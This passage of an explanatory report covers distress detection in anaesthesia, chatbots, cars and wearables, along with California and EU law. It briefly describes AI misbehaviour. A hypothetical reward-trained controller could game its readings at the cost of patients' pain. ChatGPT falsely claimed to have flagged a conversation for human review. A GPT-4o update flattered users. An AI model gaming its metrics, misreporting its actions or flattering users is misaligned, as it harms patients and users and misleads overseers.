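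The cause of a sign of pain is much easier to identify in the operating theatre. The staff know when the surgeon starts cutting, and more opioid is a reasonable response to most of what the surgeon does. The care robot has no such clearly timed event to link distress to, and no single response that suits most causes.

The nociception also comes from the surgery, not the pump. When ANI falls, the controller treats the effects of the surgeon's work, and the surgeon carries on. The blood pressure rule is the closest thing to an oversight signal in the Lille system, since it makes the machine stop when its own drug may be harming the patient. That rule sets a fixed limit on a direct measurement of the danger instead of relying on an estimate of what somebody feels. A robot could have a similar rule for pressure on a patient's arm.

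The Lille controller followed fixed rules and didn't learn from the results, so it couldn't learn to improve the readings without treating pain. Mogianos and Persson note that the depth of anaesthesia and drugs that act on the heart and blood vessels can affect the indices. A controller that was rewarded for good readings and could choose among several drugs might therefore learn to deepen the anaesthesia or give a heart drug instead of a painkiller. This could improve the readings just as much but leave the patient in more pain on waking.

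## Distress detection in products people use, and the law

Far more people encounter distress detection in a chatbot than in an operating theatre. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT. OpenAI's software checks what they write for signs of crisis. The practice is fairly recent. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators used to look for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for self-harm or psychological distress.

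### How chatbots respond

On Claude.ai, a small AI model scans conversations and can trigger a banner with details of crisis helplines. Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists the triggers in its protocol on suicide and self-harm. They include a user's own suicidal thoughts, a request for advice on helping somebody else, and fiction that centres on the subject, so a novelist who isn't in distress may see the banner. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says the company would rather offer help unnecessarily than miss somebody who could use it. The user can dismiss the banner and won't see it again for about two hours, so a false alarm is only a minor interruption.

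ChatGPT has a wider range of responses. In September 2025, OpenAI began passing some conversations that show acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI says such models apply its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). ChatGPT can also use what OpenAI calls safety summaries, short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. A request that looks harmless on its own may need more caution if the same person was talking about suicide the day before. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the model can then withhold details, try to calm the situation or suggest something safer.

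Some responses involve other people. Since May 2026, adults have been able to nominate a friend or relative as a Trusted Contact, who has a week to accept the role. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes what happens if the software detects a possibly serious risk of self-harm:

1. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
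2. Specially trained staff review the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
3. If the staff agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a brief message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in. It contains no details of the chat.

Parents can get similar alerts about a teenager whose account they have linked to their own. *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm* (Jackson, 2025) describes the same combination of automated detection and human review, and *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) describes alerts about eating disorders as well. If a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, OpenAI staff can ban the account and may report an imminent threat to the police. When OpenAI described this policy in 2025, it was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

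Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end a conversation in rare cases of abuse, as part of its exploratory work on the welfare of AI models, according to ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being*. The feature is not meant for cases where the user is distressed.

The AI industry hasn't agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts or how to respond to them appropriately, according to Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit coalition that includes AI companies.

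### How many people, and how good the replies are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users showed signs of three kinds of problem. It also reports how often an updated version of GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines in deliberately difficult test conversations.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Replies that followed guidelines, before and after the update |
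|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77%, 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50%, 97% |

(For suicide, the share of messages also includes implicit signs and thoughts without a plan.)

If the same percentages applied to a billion people, about 1.5 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, and 700,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI didn't update the estimates in its February and May 2026 posts on the subject.

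Small detector errors could badly distort these estimates because the signs are so rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.05% of ordinary messages would produce OpenAI's whole suicide figure even if no message was about suicide. Verily's crisis filter, one of the better detectors described earlier, wrongly flagged 1% of the messages in its test that weren't about suicide, 20 times that rate. If suicide messages were as rare as OpenAI estimates, only about one in 22 of that filter's suicide alarms would be real. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of cases, but it doesn't publish the sensitivity or specificity of its detectors.

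The last column of the table gives scores for the model's replies, not for how well it detects distress, and an automated grader assigned them. Clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. A score of 97% therefore shows that the model follows OpenAI's guidelines closely, but it is much weaker evidence that clinicians would approve of its replies.

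The gains from safety summaries are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI doesn't give a starting rate. It says that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spread over several conversations, which could mean a rise from 40% to 56% or from 70% to 97%.

Anthropic found that its models did worse in longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.5, which it has since replaced, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 86% of longer scenarios. In another test, the model continued real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, and it recovered in 91% of them. These tests also measured the model's replies, and Anthropic gives no error rate for the classifier that triggers the banner.

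### Detection without action

Detecting distress correctly doesn't help if the alert never arrives. In 2026, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, set up more than a dozen new teenage ChatGPT accounts linked to parents' accounts and used them to explicitly discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. The parents' accounts received no alerts from these new accounts, only from accounts with weeks of such conversations. The test produced two alerts in total, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

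OpenAI disputes the findings. It says a newly linked account can take hours to activate, so most of the tests may have finished before the alerts were working, according to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough. If it is right, OpenAI may be waiting for evidence to accumulate before it alerts a parent. That would reduce false alarms, but it would also fail a teenager whose first message about suicide is urgent. The failure on explicit disclosures is more worrying than the figure of two alerts in 450 prompts, which isn't a sensitivity because not every prompt necessarily warranted an alert.

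The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and did not intervene, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. A California court has since combined a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks people to reserve judgment until the facts emerge. If the allegation is true, better detection would not have helped, because the system had already flagged hundreds of his messages.

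Human review can also become a bottleneck. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

### When the chatbot is the problem

These policies all treat a user's distress as a sign that the person may be in crisis, not as evidence that the chatbot did something wrong. The remedy is to reply more gently, refer the person to a helpline or involve a relative. If ChatGPT frightened a user with a false claim about an illness, the same process would send them to a helpline without necessarily correcting the claim.

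OpenAI's category of emotional reliance comes closest, because ChatGPT must play some part in a user's attachment to it. The company trains the model to respond by encouraging relationships with real people. Passing a distressed user to another model also implies that the original model might respond badly, though not that it caused the distress.

Even a deliberate complaint may never reach a person. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT repeatedly told a user named Brooks that it had flagged their conversation for human review as a serious incident, though it had no ability to do so. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claim so convincing that he wondered whether the company had added the feature since he left. A reporting feature that only appears to work is worse than none, since the user may stop looking for another way to report the problem.

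Approval can also mislead a company. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that good results in A/B tests, which give different users different versions, persuaded OpenAI to release it. OpenAI's first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The extra reward for thumbs-up ratings, described earlier, was part of the cause.

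Users also helped to expose the mistake by complaining that the model had become fawning. A thumbs-up for a single reply couldn't reveal this, because flattery may seem harmless until it is repeated. The complaints were more useful because users had time to notice the pattern and could say what was wrong.

### Cars that ask before they stop

Cars already use signals from the driver's body to determine when to stop, without estimating how the driver feels. Under the EU's General Safety Regulation, new cars have needed a drowsiness warning since July 2024 and a distraction warning since July 2026. The distraction system must warn a driver who looks down, for example at a phone, for 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h or for six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Cars that only assist with steering also check for hands on the wheel.

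Cars that can drive themselves on motorways go further. UN Regulation No. 157, which applies in the EU, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which need a driver who is ready to take over. The sequence is as follows:

1. The car checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. At least two kinds of sign must have confirmed this in the past 30 seconds.
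2. If they haven't, the car warns the driver.
3. If the driver still doesn't respond within 15 seconds, the car asks them to take over.
4. If nothing happens for at least another ten seconds, the car turns on its hazard lights, slows down and stops.

A driver who loses consciousness at 130 km/h could therefore travel nearly two kilometres in the 55 seconds before the car begins to slow. The delay is tolerable because the car still steers and brakes competently.

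Closed eyes might mean sleep, a sneeze or low sun, but the car doesn't have to decide which. It turns an ambiguous reaction into a question that the driver can answer deliberately, and it stops only if there is no answer. Suppose a camera wrongly flags an alert driver twice an hour, and the driver misses one prompt in 100. If the car stopped at every flag, it would make two needless stops an hour. If it stops only after the driver has missed two prompts in a row, it makes one in about 5,000 hours. (That assumes the misses are independent, which they wouldn't be if the driver was playing loud music.)

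False warnings still occur, and they may be more common for some drivers than for others. In 2022, the Chinese car blogger Chang Yan complained that an Xpeng car's driver-assistance software had mistaken his small eyes for a sign of sleepiness, though one complaint can't establish an error rate.

Asking works especially well in a car because the system exists to detect drivers who can't answer. The nursing-home robot couldn't treat silence as a sign of danger, because a patient with dementia may not answer even when nothing is wrong.

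### Wearables that start a conversation

Researchers are also connecting wearables to chatbots so that people don't have to ask for help. *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) describes UbiMyTherapist, a University of Ottawa prototype that estimates a user's emotional state from heart rate variability, tone of voice and text. The prototype can reply to a user or start the conversation.

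Karim Al Ghoul, who led the research, had 24 people compare the full prototype with three simpler versions of GPT-4o: the ordinary model, one with special instructions and one that could retrieve relevant documents. His 2026 thesis, *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution*, reports that people perceived more empathy and had a better overall experience when the system combined retrieval with their circumstances and emotional history. Since this adds several kinds of information at once, the gain can't be credited to the pulse or voice readings alone. Participants tested only the mode in which the user speaks first, so the experiment can't show whether the system interrupts people at the right moments.

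Deciding when to intervene may be harder than detecting distress. Two researchers who used chatbots triggered by their own wearables for 22 days found most of the detected events meaningful, but thought only one in five warranted an intervention. *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026) presents a similar prototype, EmBot, to mental health experts and treats their comments as guidance for longer trials.

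### What the law requires of companion chatbots

California now requires some of these chatbot responses by law. SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. Their operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

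From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number won't show how well they detect crises. A company could double it by lowering its detection threshold and referring more people who aren't in crisis, while a company with few referrals might have few users in crisis or a poor detector. The law requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods, but not to report missed cases or whether the chatbot contributed to the distress.

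### Could an employer read a supervisor's face?

The EU's AI Act restricts distress detection in workplaces and education rather than requiring it. The Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions there, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble gives reasons that match the psychological evidence: expressions of emotion vary between cultures, situations and individuals, and the systems have limited reliability.

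The preamble doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so a camera that checks whether a lorry driver is falling asleep is outside the ban. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which aren't binding, also exclude emotions inferred from the content of written text, because text isn't biometric data (measurements of a person's body or behaviour), unlike data from faces, voices and heartbeats.

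Suppose a company in Rotterdam employs Eva to supervise warehouse robots, and wants to use a webcam to pause them whenever she looks alarmed. The system would infer an emotion, alarm, from her face while she is at work, so the ban applies unless the company qualifies for an exception. The Act has no exception for consent, so Eva's agreement would not change this.

The company could argue that the webcam is there for safety, since a robot might crush someone. The Commission reads this exception narrowly. It covers threats to life and health but not to property, and the system has to be necessary and proportionate. That would be hard to show when Eva could have a stop button and the robots could have sensors that detect a person in their path. The poor link between fear and facial expression would weaken the case further. If Eva supervised AI agents that process invoices, the company would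 have no safety argument, because a mistake would cost only money. It also couldn't justify the webcam as a way to look after her well-being, because under the guidelines the exceptions don't cover general monitoring of stress at work.

Instead, the company could lawfully check that Eva is awake, give her a button, or act on what she types. Software that tracks where she is looking may also be allowed if it doesn't infer an emotion, since the guidelines accept this kind of eye tracking in online exams. A headband that detects error-related potentials is a harder case, because being frustrated by a mistake is an emotion but noticing the mistake arguably isn't.

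Even if an emotion detector qualified for the safety exception, the Act would class it as high-risk, which brings further duties such as managing risks, checking data quality and arranging human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for such systems, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not change the workplace ban.

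### Privacy and people who never agreed

EU data protection law also generally requires explicit consent, or another ground listed in the law, for using information about health, which can include an estimate of someone's pain. Consent has to be freely given, and European regulators doubt that employees can usually refuse an employer freely. A nursing-home resident with advanced dementia may be unable to consent, so her care home would need another legal ground for using a camera to estimate her pain.

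Chatbot companies limit what they share from users' conversations. Anthropic says it doesn't send conversations to helplines. A Trusted Contact learns only that self-harm came up, and both people must agree to the arrangement, which either can end. But users often talk about other people. If a user asks Claude how to help a suicidal friend, the classifier processes details of the friend's mental state, and the friend may never know.

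Cameras and microphones capture bystanders even more easily. A robot watching the woman in the sling might also film her daughter, the patient in the next bed and the nurse. The AI Act requires users of emotion-recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them, but informing the daughter doesn't mean she has consented. The nurse is at work, so unless an exception applies, the robot mustn't be used to infer her emotions, and its software would have to pick out the face of the woman in the sling and ignore the nurse's.

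The EU's General Safety Regulation protects drivers more simply. It requires drowsiness and distraction systems to keep their data inside the car's closed loop, withhold it from third parties and delete it immediately after processing. A care robot could follow the same rule, but if it deleted every recording, the care home could not check later whose pain the robot had missed.
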